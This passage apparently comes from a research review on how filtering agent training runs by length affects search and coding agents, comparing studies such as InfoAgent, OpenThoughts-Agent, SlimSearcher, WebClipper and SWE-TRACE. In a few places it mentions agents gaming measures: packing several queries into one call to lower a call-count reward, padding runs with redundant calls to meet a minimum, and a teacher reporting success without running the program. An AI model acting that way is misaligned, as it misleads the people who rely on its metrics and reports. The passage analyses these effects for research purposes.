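Average length also predicts the final score poorly across recipes. Du and colleagues report that the training data for RedSearcher, another agent of about the same size, averages 36.01 steps. That is well below the average for the first OpenSeeker, yet RedSearcher scored 42.1 percent on BrowseComp and OpenSeeker scored 29.5. RedSearcher also had additional pre-training and reinforcement learning, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, its score shows that an agent can do well on hard searches without training on the longest trajectories.

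Among these recipes, Iris comes closest to a replication, because a different team also combined graph-based questions, a strong teacher and a minimum number of tool-call turns. Its smaller, 35-billion-parameter model scored 64.7 percent on BrowseComp in September 2026, and 82.2 percent when it could clear a full context and start again. The first figure can be compared with OpenSeeker-v2's 46.0 percent, since neither involved clearing the context. But Iris started from a newer base model and added reinforcement learning, and the analysis by Liu and colleagues varies how the agent manages its context, not K.

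### Separating the filter from the rest of the recipe

These scores show that an agent trained with a minimum-call filter can perform well on hard questions. OpenSeeker-v2 matched systems with much heavier training, which would be unlikely if removing short runs seriously damaged an agent's ability to search. The filter may still have lowered its scores by a few points, or contributed most of the gain. Published recipes are also a biased sample, because a team that tried a strict minimum and got a worse agent would be less likely to publish the result.

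Comparing recipes that have a minimum with recipes that don't is not much better evidence of the minimum's effect. *WebSailor-V2* and *OpenSeeker-v2* start from the same base model and score 24.4 and 46.0 percent on BrowseComp after SFT alone. Only *OpenSeeker-v2* reports a minimum, but differences in the questions and teachers can evidently move the score by several points, since the first version of OpenSeeker, with another set of questions, had already reached 29.5 percent using SFT alone. No one has measured how much of the rest of the 21.6-point gap these differences explain.

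A cleaner test would train several copies of the same model on trajectories from one pool of correct runs, changing only the threshold and controlling for the amount of training text. *PRIOR* (2026) uses a design of this kind, but for agents that use image tools, not web search. It compares training sets of runs with one call, two or three calls, and at least four calls, each with 2,000 examples and roughly the same total number of tokens. Every set also includes the same 500 examples with no tool calls, so even the models given long runs are also trained on cases where it is right to answer immediately.

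The test could separate the filter's effect on difficulty from its effect on padding by including a version that uses the median rule from the worked example to drop whole questions instead of individual runs. If that version matched the minimum-call filter's accuracy with fewer calls, the benefit would have come from the harder questions, and the filter would have added some unnecessary calls.

The effect on easy questions has to be measured separately, because the benchmarks in these reports consist mostly of hard questions and reward only correct answers. The most useful measure would be the number of calls an agent makes on simple questions before and after training. Mei and colleagues report a similar comparison for SearchArt, but on the hard questions of BrowseComp. Training raised the average from 34.1 to 37.6 turns, while the median stayed at 20. Most of the increase was in the longest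 runs, with the 90th percentile rising from 81.0 to 98.8 turns. Accuracy rose from 61.0 to 70.1 percent, so the agent apparently learned to persist on difficult questions without lengthening its typical search. The minimum of three turns probably contributed little, because the training trajectories were already long and the reinforcement learning stage separately rewarded the number of turns. A student model trained with a stricter minimum could show the same increase on BrowseComp and still make unnecessary calls on simple questions, such as six calls to look up a date.

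## Controlled tests of keeping longer trajectories

Few researchers have isolated the effect of length by training one copy of a model on longer runs and another on shorter ones, and only one such test appears to involve web search. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split their training data at ten tool calls and trained one student model on each part.

### A split at ten calls for search agents

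Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built their questions from trees of linked Wikipedia facts and made the names and dates vague. The teacher, OpenAI's o3, averaged 20.3 tool calls in a sample of 800 runs. The student was Qwen3-14B, an open model. In the tests, it had a 32,000-token context and had to answer even if it filled that context. One of the three benchmarks, WebWalkerQA, tests whether an agent can find information by following links through websites.

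| Benchmark | Training runs | Accuracy | Calls per question | Context ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Under 10 calls | 2.8% | 8.8 | 5% |
| BrowseComp | 10 calls or more | 7.1% | 37.1 | 80% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Under 10 calls | 5.9% | 4.0 | 3% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10 calls or more | 15.6% | 33.1 | 71% |
| WebWalkerQA | Under 10 calls | 36.2% | 5.6 | 2% |
| WebWalkerQA | 10 calls or more | 47.2% | 24.1 | 33% |

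The student trained on long runs was more accurate on every benchmark, but it made four to eight times as many calls. On WebWalkerQA, it made about 168 extra calls for each additional correct answer. It also often failed to stop before running out of context. On BrowseComp, this may just mean that it had not yet found a very obscure answer. That explanation is less convincing on WebWalkerQA, where the other student answered more than a third of the questions correctly with fewer than six calls each. Zhang and colleagues describe the behaviour as excessive tool calling, although they did not count the unnecessary calls.

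The training setup may have caused some of this. Zhang and colleagues truncated trajectories at 32,000 tokens, and each opened page can add up to 2,048, so about sixteen long pages would fill the limit. Truncated trajectories lost their endings, including the decision to stop, and nearly all of them would have been in the longer group. A larger training context might therefore reduce the excess without any change to the filter.

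It is also unclear what caused the gain in accuracy. Splitting the runs at ten calls also splits the questions by difficulty, since o3 would have finished the easier ones sooner. Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of either group, but an average of 20.3 calls suggests that the longer group had more trajectories and much more text. Harder questions, more text and more persistent searching could each explain why the model trained on the longer group did better.

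Few developers would train only on short runs, so to decide whether to apply a minimum, they would need to compare the longer group with the full data set. The main results in *InfoAgent* allow a rough comparison. After SFT on all 14,000 trajectories, the student scored 4.7 percent on BrowseComp, 17.0 on BrowseComp-ZH and 41.5 on WebWalkerQA. The student trained only on long runs did better on two of the three and slightly worse on BrowseComp-ZH. If these scores are taken at face value, nearly three-quarters of the total gap in the table comes from the harm of training only on short runs, and the rest from the benefit of removing short runs. But the main results average four attempts per question and may not have used the same context limit, so differences of a few points mean little.

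Zhang and colleagues recommend training mostly on long trajectories, with a small proportion of short ones to limit excessive tool calls. This is plausible because the short trajectories would supply examples of early stopping that are otherwise missing. However, Zhang and colleagues give no results for different proportions, and no published test of search agents seems to compare several filtering thresholds.

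### A minimum of five turns for coding agents

The most careful test of a minimum comes from coding. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, reports more than 100 experiments on training data for agents that run commands and edit files in a computer terminal. For each experiment, the team trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories, usually generated by a compressed version of the open model GLM-4.7.

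They tested every student on three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that involve fixing real bugs in Python projects, and they used 100 of them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 difficult terminal tasks, from system administration to biology, and OpenThoughts-TBLite has 100 similar tasks with a wider range of difficulty. Each student attempted every task three times.

One set of experiments compared three filters for the teacher's runs. The first removed runs with fewer than five turns, the second removed runs that hit a time limit, and the third removed runs by subagents, which assist the main agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with standard errors.

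| Filter | SWE-Bench Verified | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 turns | 29.0 ± 1.6 | 19.1 ± 1.6 | 11.6 ± 1.3 | 19.9 |
| No timeouts | 26.7 ± 1.7 | 18.0 ± 1.6 | 10.5 ± 1.2 | 18.4 |
| No subagent runs | 23.0 ± 1.6 | 17.3 ± 1.6 | 10.9 ± 1.4 | 17.1 |

The five-turn minimum scored highest on all three benchmarks, but its average lead over the timeout filter was only 1.5 points. If the errors on the three benchmarks are independent, the standard error of that lead is about 1.2 points, so chance could easily explain it.

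This comparison also has no student trained on unfiltered runs. The nearest equivalent, from an earlier stage of the project, was trained with the same teacher and averaged 18.2. Compared with that student, applying the minimum added 1.7 points, mostly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and removing timeouts made almost no difference.

### Matching the amount of training text

As with OpenSeeker-v2, some of the gain could come simply from having more text to imitate. Raoof and colleagues found that the filtered set had about 45 percent more tokens than an unfiltered set with the same number of trajectories.

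Raoof and colleagues therefore built two more training sets with almost exactly the same number of tokens. One contained only trajectories of at least five turns. The other was a random sample from the same pool, which took 47 percent more trajectories to reach the same total.

| | At least 5 turns | Random sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 9,859 | 14,470 | |
| Tokens | 144.76 million | 144.78 million | |
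| SWE-Bench Verified | 24.7 ± 1.6 | 19.3 ± 1.6 | +5.4 |
| TBLite | 18.4 ± 1.7 | 17.1 ± 1.5 | +1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.9 ± 1.4 | 7.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 |
| Average | 18.0 | 14.5 | +3.5 |

The average gain of 3.5 points is nearly three times its standard error, again assuming independent errors. The gains on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 are each a little over twice their standard errors, while the gain on TBLite is well within the noise. The random sample also contained more complete runs, and so more examples of how a task ends, but the student trained on it still did worse. This is good evidence that the filter improved the data in some way other than adding text.

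The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they cover repeated attempts by one trained model, not repeated training. Raoof and colleagues measured variation between training runs only for reinforcement learning, where three nearly identical runs differed by about 2 points. The SFT experiments show similar gaps. Two students trained on sets with a five-turn minimum, each with about 10,000 trajectories, averaged 19.9 and 18.0 and differed by 4.3 points on SWE-Bench Verified. The students trained on unfiltered trajectories differed even more, averaging 18.2 and 14.5. Differences in the tasks may explain some of this, but a gain of 3.5 points from a single pair of training runs still needs to be replicated.

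Five turns is a low threshold for this kind of work. On SWE-Bench Verified, a related 8-billion-parameter student with the same teacher averaged 20 messages and 31 tool calls per task. Even so, the filter probably removed a large part of the pool. The kept runs averaged about 14,700 tokens and the randomly chosen ones about 10,000. If the kept runs are typical of those with at least five turns, at least 32 percent of the pool had fewer than five. The experiment shows that removing these very short runs helped, but it doesn't show whether a minimum of 20 or 60 turns would help more.

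The short runs may also have been worse for reasons largely unrelated to persistence. None of the project's filters for SFT data checks whether the teacher completed the task. In a three-turn coding run, the teacher may have given up or reported success without running the program. A minimum length would remove many such failures, partly substituting for a correctness check. Most search recipes already discard wrong answers before they count calls, so a minimum would have fewer bad short runs to remove and could well help less.

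Raoof and colleagues report the accuracy of these students but not how many turns they took. The students may have become more thorough, or they may have learned better habits from the kept runs without working much longer. Without turn counts on easy and hard tasks, the experiment can't show whether the minimum led them to pad their runs.

The team adopted the minimum for its final set of 100,000 trajectories. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on this set averaged 44.8 percent across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9 percent for the strongest earlier open-data model in the comparison. But the team did not train a version at this scale without the filter. The student scored 23.6 percent on one of the seven benchmarks, a text-only part of GAIA. The agents had no search engine interface in that test, so the project offers little direct evidence about web search.

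### Choosing tasks by the length of a model's response

If a minimum mainly selects harder tasks, a developer could choose those tasks before recording any runs. Raoof and colleagues tested one way to do this, using the length of GPT-5's response to each task description as a sign of the task's difficulty. They compared student models trained on the tasks with the longest responses, the tasks with the shortest, or a random selection.

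| Tasks chosen | SWE-Bench Verified | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest responses | 22.7 ± 1.5 | 19.5 ± 1.7 | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 17.4 |
| Shortest responses | 21.3 ± 1.7 | 16.9 ± 1.7 | 9.7 ± 1.2 | 16.0 |
| Random | 19.7 ± 1.7 | 14.8 ± 1.4 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | 14.1 |

Choosing the longest responses gained 3.3 points over the random choice, about the same as the minimum gained in the matched test. Choosing the shortest responses also gained 1.9 points. The gain from the longest responses fits the idea that harder tasks make better training data. But if response length measured difficulty and difficulty were what mattered, choosing the shortest should have done worse than the random choice, which contains tasks of every length.

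One explanation is that the random selection did badly by chance. Raoof and colleagues also tried two selection methods unrelated to response length, and both did better than random, averaging 15.8 and 14.8. If all five selections were equally good, the random one would still have a one-in-five chance of coming last. The gain from the shortest responses is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it may not be real. The longest responses' lead over the shortest is even less certain, at 1.4 points with a standard error of about 1.3.

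It is also possible that tasks at both ends are better than those in the middle. Response length could track the source of a task as well as its difficulty. GPT-5 might write briefly about one source's tasks and at length about another's. Selecting either end would then change the mix of sources, which matters because average scores ranged from 2.0 to 18.8 across the 95 sources that the team tested separately. Comparing long and short responses within each source would remove this effect, but Raoof and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

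The method came from *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project in which some of the same researchers studied models that reason without tools. They found that choosing the questions with the longest responses worked best for mathematics and science. For code, choosing questions by difficulty, as rated by a language model, worked better. In mathematics and code, the best method beat random selection by about 4 to 6 points.

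Guha and colleagues also tested choosing answers by length. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 answers and kept half. Keeping the shortest answers gave an average of 41.1 percent, compared with 41.6 for a random half and 41.9 for all of them. For science, keeping the eight longest answers was the best filter, but training on every answer did about as well. They therefore filtered questions but not answers. These were written solutions, with no searches to repeat, so the result may not carry over to agents. It does suggest that length can help in choosing questions even when it is a poor way to choose among their answers.

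### Effects of fixing the total amount of text

A training set's total text is roughly the number of trajectories, times the calls per trajectory, times the text per call. If the calls per trajectory rise and the total stays fixed, one of the other two must fall. Raoof and colleagues let the number of trajectories fall. *PRIOR*, the study of image tools, holds both the total text and the number of trajectories roughly constant, so its longer trajectories have less text per call.

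The student models in *PRIOR* could enlarge part of an image or run Python code, and they answered 6,431 questions about charts, images and mathematics. The table shows their results after SFT, both with the tools and with them removed.

| Calls in training runs that used tools | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Questions on which it used a tool | Calls when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
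| 1 | 59.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% | 1.2 |
| 2 or 3 | 47.4% | 62.1% | 58.5% | 4.0 |
| 4 or more | 43.5% | 63.5% | 50.6% | 5.6 |

Training on longer trajectories produced students that made more tool calls and were less accurate with tools. The student trained on the longest trajectories scored 20 points higher without tools than with them, so its calls lowered its accuracy overall. This is the opposite of the pattern in *InfoAgent*. One reason is that these students could answer most of the questions without tools, so extra calls could help much less than they can on BrowseComp, where questions nearly always require a search.

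The drop in text per call may be another reason. The reasoning before each call averaged 623 tokens in the one-call runs, 302 in the middle group and 161 in the longest, so the student trained on the longest runs saw many calls with little explanation of why the agent made them. To test this, the researchers kept only the longest runs with the most reasoning before each call, while giving the student about the same total amount of training text. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on roughly a quarter of the original text did better on all five benchmarks than one trained on all of it. At least some of the damage therefore came from the sparse reasoning, and a run with many calls and fuller reasoning might be a good example to imitate.

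Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward nearly closed the gap in accuracy, bringing the three students to 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 percent, but it did so partly by reducing tool use. Afterward, the student that began with the longest runs used tools on only 5.4 percent of questions, compared with 75.0 percent for the student that began with one-call runs. A search agent could not recover this way, because it could not find the evidence without its tools. *PRIOR* comes closest to testing several thresholds, but its highest group starts at four calls, and its results apply mainly to agents that can often manage without their tools.

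### Training on failed searches

OpenResearcher compares longer and shorter trajectories indirectly, because its failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones. Li and colleagues trained one student model on correct trajectories, one on incorrect trajectories and one on a mixture. The students scored 54.8, 55.1 and 54.5 percent, respectively, on BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark has 830 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is too large to distinguish the three.

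Li and colleagues conclude that a student model can still learn from a failed run how to search, inspect evidence and decide when to stop. This is plausible for their data because the only failed runs left after their first round of filtering were complete searches with a wrong answer.

The students' training sets differed in more than length, so the result doesn't show that length makes no difference. The incorrect set had wrong answers, which could have cancelled out a benefit from longer searching. It also had a different mix of questions. The teacher failed all sixteen attempts on about 21 percent of the questions, so none of those could appear in the correct set. The teacher nearly always succeeded on about 30 percent, which would contribute very little to the incorrect set. Only around half the questions could have been well represented in both.

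The amount of training text is also unclear. Li and colleagues describe the correct set as about 55,000 trajectories, but give no size for the other two sets and no token count for any. If they used every failure, the incorrect set had about 42,000 trajectories and over 40 percent more tool calls in total than the correct set. If they gave each student the same number of training steps, all three may have processed similar amounts of text. In either case, the student trained on the incorrect set was not visibly better, despite that set's longer runs.

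This could mean that extra length stops helping once runs are already long. The successful OpenResearcher runs mostly took dozens of calls, whereas the short groups had fewer than ten calls in the *InfoAgent* test and fewer than five turns in the OpenThoughts-Agent test. Removing very short runs could therefore help even if favouring sixty calls over thirty does not. The OpenResearcher data has many runs per question, so researchers could test this more directly by training one student on the longer correct runs and another on the shorter correct runs for the same questions, with the total amount of text matched, and comparing their accuracy and number of calls.

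## Controlled tests of keeping shorter or pruned trajectories

Some developers keep only the shortest correct run for each question, the opposite of a minimum-call filter. Others cut steps from finished runs or steer the teacher model towards a shorter route as it works. Most of these methods shorten the runs without removing questions, so the training set keeps its mix of easy and hard questions.

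### Choosing the most economical correct run

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, attribute much of the waste in search agents to ordinary rejection sampling, which accepts any correct run, however redundant. As an alternative, they first removed trivial and impossible questions by trying each question four times and keeping only those with both successes and failures. For each remaining question, they then sampled several runs and kept the correct run with the best efficiency score.

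The score compares each run with the cheapest correct run for the same question. If C is the number of tool calls in a run and C_min is the fewest in any correct run, then

δ = (C − C_min) / C_min

r_tool = 2e^(−δ) / (e^(−δ) + 1)

A run with the fewest calls has δ = 0 and r_tool = 1, and r_tool falls towards zero as δ grows. A second score, r_len, applies the same formula to the number of tokens the model wrote. The rule keeps the run with the highest r_tool × r_len. The table shows the calculation for three correct runs with invented numbers.

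| Run | Calls | Tokens | r_tool | r_len | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B | 12 | 4,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| C | 30 | 8,000 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

Run B ranks above run A despite making two more calls, because run A contains 50 percent more text. Two extra calls would matter much more on an easy question. If the correct run with the fewest calls had two, a run with four would have an r_tool of only 0.54. The rule therefore allows long runs on questions that need them.

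The rule works badly if the correct run with the fewest calls contains no search. C_min is then zero, and Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This makes δ enormous for any run with a call, so the rule always keeps the run without a search. They would count this as a benefit, because they want agents to stop looking up what they already know. But the rule would also keep a lucky guess over a run that searched for the answer.

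The first test of the method used Tongyi DeepResearch, which was already a strong search agent. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tool-call rounds in brackets. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions, many of which depend more on reasoning than on search.

| Training | xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 71.3% (14.3) | 41.0% (63.7) | 68.2% (20.6) | 35.8% (23.9) |
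| SFT | 77.0% (10.2) | 42.8% (61.3) | 66.0% (21.8) | 36.6% (27.2) |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 79.0% (5.9) | 44.7% (47.6) | 70.9% (10.6) | 37.6% (19.8) |

SFT alone cut rounds by 28 percent on xbench-DeepSearch and 4 percent on BrowseComp, but raised them by 6 percent on GAIA and 14 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on GAIA, or only about two of the 103 questions. The model wrote less text on all four benchmarks, so SFT seems to have reduced its writing more reliably than its searching.

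Most of the saving in rounds came from reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a correct answer was r_tool × r_len. The combined training reduced rounds and raised accuracy on every benchmark. But the search tool accepts several queries in one call, and each call counts the same however many queries it contains. An agent could therefore make fewer calls by putting more queries into each one, and the drop in rounds would then overstate the drop in searching.

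Adding an instruction to minimise tokens and tool calls worked poorly. When Xie and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points on each benchmark, and the number of rounds fell by at most 12 percent.

### Whether unselected correct runs teach waste

Xie and colleagues argue that training on correct runs regardless of their efficiency makes a model learn "bloated patterns". Their most direct test used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general model much less skilled at search. They trained one copy with standard rejection sampling and another on the most efficient runs.

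| Training | xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 55.0% (15.0) | 2.9% (25.8) | 33.9% (11.6) | 0.9% (25.8) |
| SFT, standard selection | 73.0% (14.1) | 28.7% (66.1) | 64.1% (25.9) | 26.2% (29.4) |
| SFT, most economical runs | 74.0% (13.4) | 30.9% (65.5) | 66.5% (24.5) | 25.9% (27.9) |

Both kinds of SFT more than doubled the number of rounds on BrowseComp and GAIA, and accuracy rose greatly. Choosing economical runs reduced rounds by only 1 to 6 percent compared with standard selection, and the amount of text increased slightly on three of the four benchmarks. Nearly all the growth in search therefore came from learning to search at all. If training on the standard runs did make the model search wastefully, choosing economical runs removed little of that waste.

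There may have been few good alternative runs for the rule to select. If a question has only one correct run, both methods keep it. If the teacher makes unnecessary calls in every run, even the run with the fewest calls will include some. Xie and colleagues do not report how much shorter the selected runs were than the standard ones, so it would be hard to tell a weak filter from a student that ignores small differences in length.

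Their evidence for growing waste is stronger in reinforcement learning. Rounds on BrowseComp rose from 65.5 after SFT to 74.1 when they removed the cost terms from the reward, but fell to 47.2 with the cost terms included. Accuracy was almost the same, at 33.9 and 32.8 percent. When they instead removed the correctness requirement, the agent nearly stopped searching, averaging 0.07 rounds per question on GAIA and answering 13.6 percent correctly.

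### Cutting steps out of a finished run

Even the best of several runs can contain wasted calls. *WebClipper* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove them by identifying the steps the answer depended on. It also starts from Tongyi DeepResearch, collects four runs per question and keeps the questions that the model answered correctly in one or two of them.

A language model turns each run into a graph. Each action node is one step by the agent, and each information node is one fact that a tool returned. Arrows run from each action to the facts it produced, and from each fact to the actions in which the agent relied on it. If a later call returns a fact already in the graph, the model links the call to the existing node instead of adding another.

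A standard shortest-path algorithm, which counts each action as 1 and each fact as 0, finds the route from the question to the answer with the fewest actions. A backward pass from the answer then adds any other steps that the answer's shortest supporting paths require. Wang and colleagues delete the remaining actions. Because the language model can misread a long run, they run the whole analysis three times and accept a result only if at least two of the three give the same set of necessary actions.

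For the earlier chess question, the shortest route uses only calls 1 and 3, so pruning would remove call 4, which is redundant. It would also remove call 2, the useful dead end, unless the language model labeled call 3 as dependent on call 2's failure.

With call 2 removed, the run shows an agent that has two candidates and opens the right biography first. Wherever Wang and colleagues remove a step, they also have a language model rewrite the reasoning so that it no longer refers to the missing result. The rewriting model has access to the whole original run, including how it ended. The student may therefore learn from a choice that looks well judged only because the mistaken step was removed.

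How the passages are rewritten still affects performance. Wang and colleagues generated three versions of each changed passage and kept the one to which the original agent assigned the highest token probabilities. When they rewrote every passage without giving the rewriting model the surrounding context, performance fell sharply. A cruder method, in which one model deleted the turns it classified as redundant, lowered accuracy from 71.3 to 60.3 percent on xbench-DeepSearch and from 41.0 to 22.0 percent on BrowseComp.

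The full method did much better. The next table again gives accuracy and average rounds.

| Added training data | xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% (14.3) | 41.0% (63.7) | 68.2% (20.6) | 35.8% (23.9) |
| Unpruned runs | 74.6% (17.1) | 46.7% (63.8) | 68.3% (23.5) | 36.3% (23.7) |
| Pruned runs | 71.3% (10.8) | 42.7% (56.5) | 68.4% (14.4) | 35.3% (18.6) |
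| Pruned runs, plus runs with nothing to prune | 73.3% (12.6) | 46.7% (60.4) | 69.5% (19.9) | 36.1% (21.1) |

The unpruned row is a better test of whether training on correct runs makes an agent wasteful than the one in *SlimSearcher*, because here Tongyi DeepResearch trained on its own runs. Rounds rose by 20 percent on xbench-DeepSearch and 14 percent on GAIA, but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on xbench-DeepSearch and only 0.1 on GAIA, so the extra rounds on GAIA look mostly wasted. Some of the increase could also come from the training questions. The agent had failed at least half its attempts on each one, so its successful runs were probably longer than usual.

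Pruning reduced rounds on every benchmark without a clear loss of accuracy from the starting point. However, the student trained on unpruned runs was more accurate on three of the four benchmarks, including by 4.0 points on BrowseComp. Some of the deleted steps may have taught it something useful about difficult searches. The largest reduction in rounds was on GAIA. Wang and colleagues say that about 15 percent of its questions are puzzles that depend on reasoning rather than search, so an agent can often drop calls there without losing accuracy.

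Training on the mixed set recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The set's additional runs covered other questions of similar difficulty, and the graph analysis had found nothing in them to remove. They were longer on average than the pruned runs. The student trained on the mixture matched the BrowseComp score of the student trained on unpruned runs and used 5 to 27 percent fewer rounds across the four benchmarks. Part of this gain could come from the added questions or from the added examples of long searches in which most calls were needed.

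### Shorter routes for coding agents

Developers of coding agents can judge individual steps more directly, because tests show whether a change moved the program closer to working. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) use these judgments to shorten trajectories as the teacher produces them. They inserted bugs into real software projects, so they knew in advance which tests should fail and which code needed repair.

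At each step, the teacher proposes several actions of different kinds, such as locating the fault, editing a file or running a test. A checker scores each proposal on how far it advances the repair and what it reveals, then subtracts penalties for length and repetition. The agent takes the highest-scoring action. Once it has fixed the bug, a second pass deletes actions whose removal leaves the solution working, such as repeated file reads and edits that the agent later overwrote.

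Han and colleagues compared students trained on these shortened runs with students trained on ordinary successful runs, using the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified.

| Student | Training runs | Tasks solved | Average steps | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Ordinary | 33.6% | 74 | 33.0 million |
| 4 billion parameters | Shortened | 37.8% | 66 | 25.9 million |
| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 56.4% | 77 | 37.2 million |
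| 30 billion parameters | Shortened | 59.2% | 69 | 26.3 million |

Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither the 4.2-point gain nor the 2.8-point gain is conclusive by itself. Seeing gains at both sizes makes chance a less likely explanation. Steps fell by about 10 percent and tokens by 22 to 29 percent, so the students also wrote less per step.

The shortened runs also contained better decisions than the ordinary ones, because the checker had the bug's location and kept steering the teacher towards it. Han and colleagues did not train a student on the guided runs before the final deletions, which would have separated the effect of better decisions from the effect of shorter runs.

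Privileged information can also lead a guided run to include steps that nothing visible to the agent would justify. *From Patches to Trajectories* tries to prevent this in a similar method for coding agents. The teacher does not see the known fix, and a separate check requires each step to be supported by what the agent has already found. The method then keeps the shortest effective segments. With only 1,800 training tasks, it raised the score on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 10.8 points over SFT on runs filtered by outcome, and lowered the cost per task by about 15 percent. Here too, the runs were both shorter and better informed, so the gains cannot be attributed to length alone.

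*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) tested selecting agent runs without changing them. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights. Han scored about 32,000 successful coding runs on efficiency and style. The efficiency score gave equal weight to how often the agent repeated nearly the same action after an error and how its number of steps compared with the median for the same task. The style score measured how varied the agent's actions were and how much it used the information it found.

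The student model had 7 billion parameters, and models of that size solve only about 1 percent of SWE-Bench Verified. Han therefore measured each student's loss on recorded runs outside its training data. A lower loss means better prediction of those runs, but not necessarily more solved tasks or less waste. None of the 16 fine-tuned students learned to write tool calls in the required format.

In Han's test with 2,000 training runs, a student trained on the runs with the highest combined scores had a 3.6 percent lower loss than one trained on randomly chosen runs, when both were tested on high-scoring runs. On randomly chosen test runs the two students were about equal, with losses of 0.3943 and 0.3939, and on low-scoring runs the student trained on high-scoring data did worse. That student had apparently learned to predict high-scoring runs in particular. Removing step count from the score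 changed the loss by only 0.0016, well within chance, at the one size where Han tested it. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 runs lowered the loss by about 13 percent under either selection rule.

### Short runs with many calls

Selecting for short trajectories can reward different behavior depending on how length is measured. In *Search More, Think Less*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2026) trained an agent that splits a question into parts and investigates several at once. When a question had more than one successful trajectory, the team kept the one with the fewest steps. It also required an average of at least three tool calls per step and capped each trajectory at 64,000 tokens.

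These rules favour a run that makes many calls in few steps. On BrowseComp, the resulting agent averaged 60.4 steps and 3.5 calls per step, or about 211 calls per question, while Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 75.2 steps with one call each. Their accuracy was similar, at about 44 and 43.4 percent. Parallel calls can save waiting time, but the agent still made nearly three times as many search calls as Tongyi DeepResearch.

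The OPPO team did not train a student without the shortest-run rule, so the rule's effect is unknown. The minimum of three calls per step could encourage padding, because an agent can raise its average by adding a redundant query to a step that needed only two.

### Dropping the last steps of a long continuation

The last steps of a difficult run are sometimes poor examples. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests this for a student that has already learned from complete demonstrations. The student attempts a task, the teacher takes over at a random point, and the student then trains on what the teacher did next. One version keeps only cases where the student's attempt failed and the teacher's continuation succeeded.

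For that version, the researchers dropped everything after the teacher's first few steps. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, they kept three steps. This removed 1.6 percent of the teacher's text in the training set, a total that includes the complete demonstrations, and raised accuracy by 0.34 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.66. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they kept five steps. This removed 2.2 percent of the teacher's text and raised accuracy by 1.40 points, but the interval ran from −0.93 to 3.73.

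The researchers suspect that the longest continuations came from a teacher that struggled before it succeeded. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because only the HotpotQA result, out of twelve comparisons of this kind, showed a gain whose interval excluded zero. When they kept successful continuations from all the student's attempts, dropping the late steps made almost no difference on HotpotQA and lowered the ALFWorld score by 1.96 points, which could also be due to chance.

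Stopping the teacher too early did more harm. In a version that also kept failed continuations, stopping after three steps on ALFWorld lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with letting the teacher finish. Stopping after five steps lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be chance, and used 22 percent fewer teacher tokens. All these students also trained on complete demonstrations, so they still saw how tasks end.

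### Whether these results conflict with the gains from longer data

OpenThoughts-Agent gained 3.5 points from removing runs of fewer than five turns, while SWE-TRACE gained 2.8 and 4.2 points from shortening runs. These results are compatible because removing very short runs is a different change from shortening runs. The students trained on SWE-TRACE's shortened runs still took 66 or 69 steps per task, so that result is not evidence that runs of three or four turns make good training data.

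| Comparison | What differed | Tasks or questions | Amount of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search runs split at ten calls | Which runs entered the set | Different mix | Probably different |
| Five-turn minimum for coding | Which runs entered the set | Different mix | Matched |
| Most economical correct run | Which run represents a question | Apparently the same | Not reported |
| Graph pruning | Steps within a run | Partly different | Less in pruned runs |
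| Guided coding runs | How the teacher worked, and later deletions | Same collection | Less in shortened runs |
| Late teacher steps removed | End of each continuation | The same | Within about 2 percent |

The tests of longer trajectories mostly changed which questions the student saw, while the tests of shorter ones mostly changed how the teacher answered them. A developer can therefore prefer both harder questions and shorter runs. *SlimSearcher* and *WebClipper* both do this, first dropping questions that the agent always answers correctly and then shortening trajectories. Like the median rule, dropping those questions has part of the same effect as a minimum-call filter.

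In the invented example from the theory section, the teacher padded one run in five. If a developer draws four runs per question and keeps the shortest, at least one of the four will have no padding 99.8 percent of the time, so padding almost disappears. However, the average training run then has only 5.7 calls, because most questions need just 3. If the developer drops the easy questions first, the average rises to 12 calls and the runs still contain almost no padding. The 6-call minimum produced a similar average of 12.8 calls, but 45 percent of the runs contained padding.

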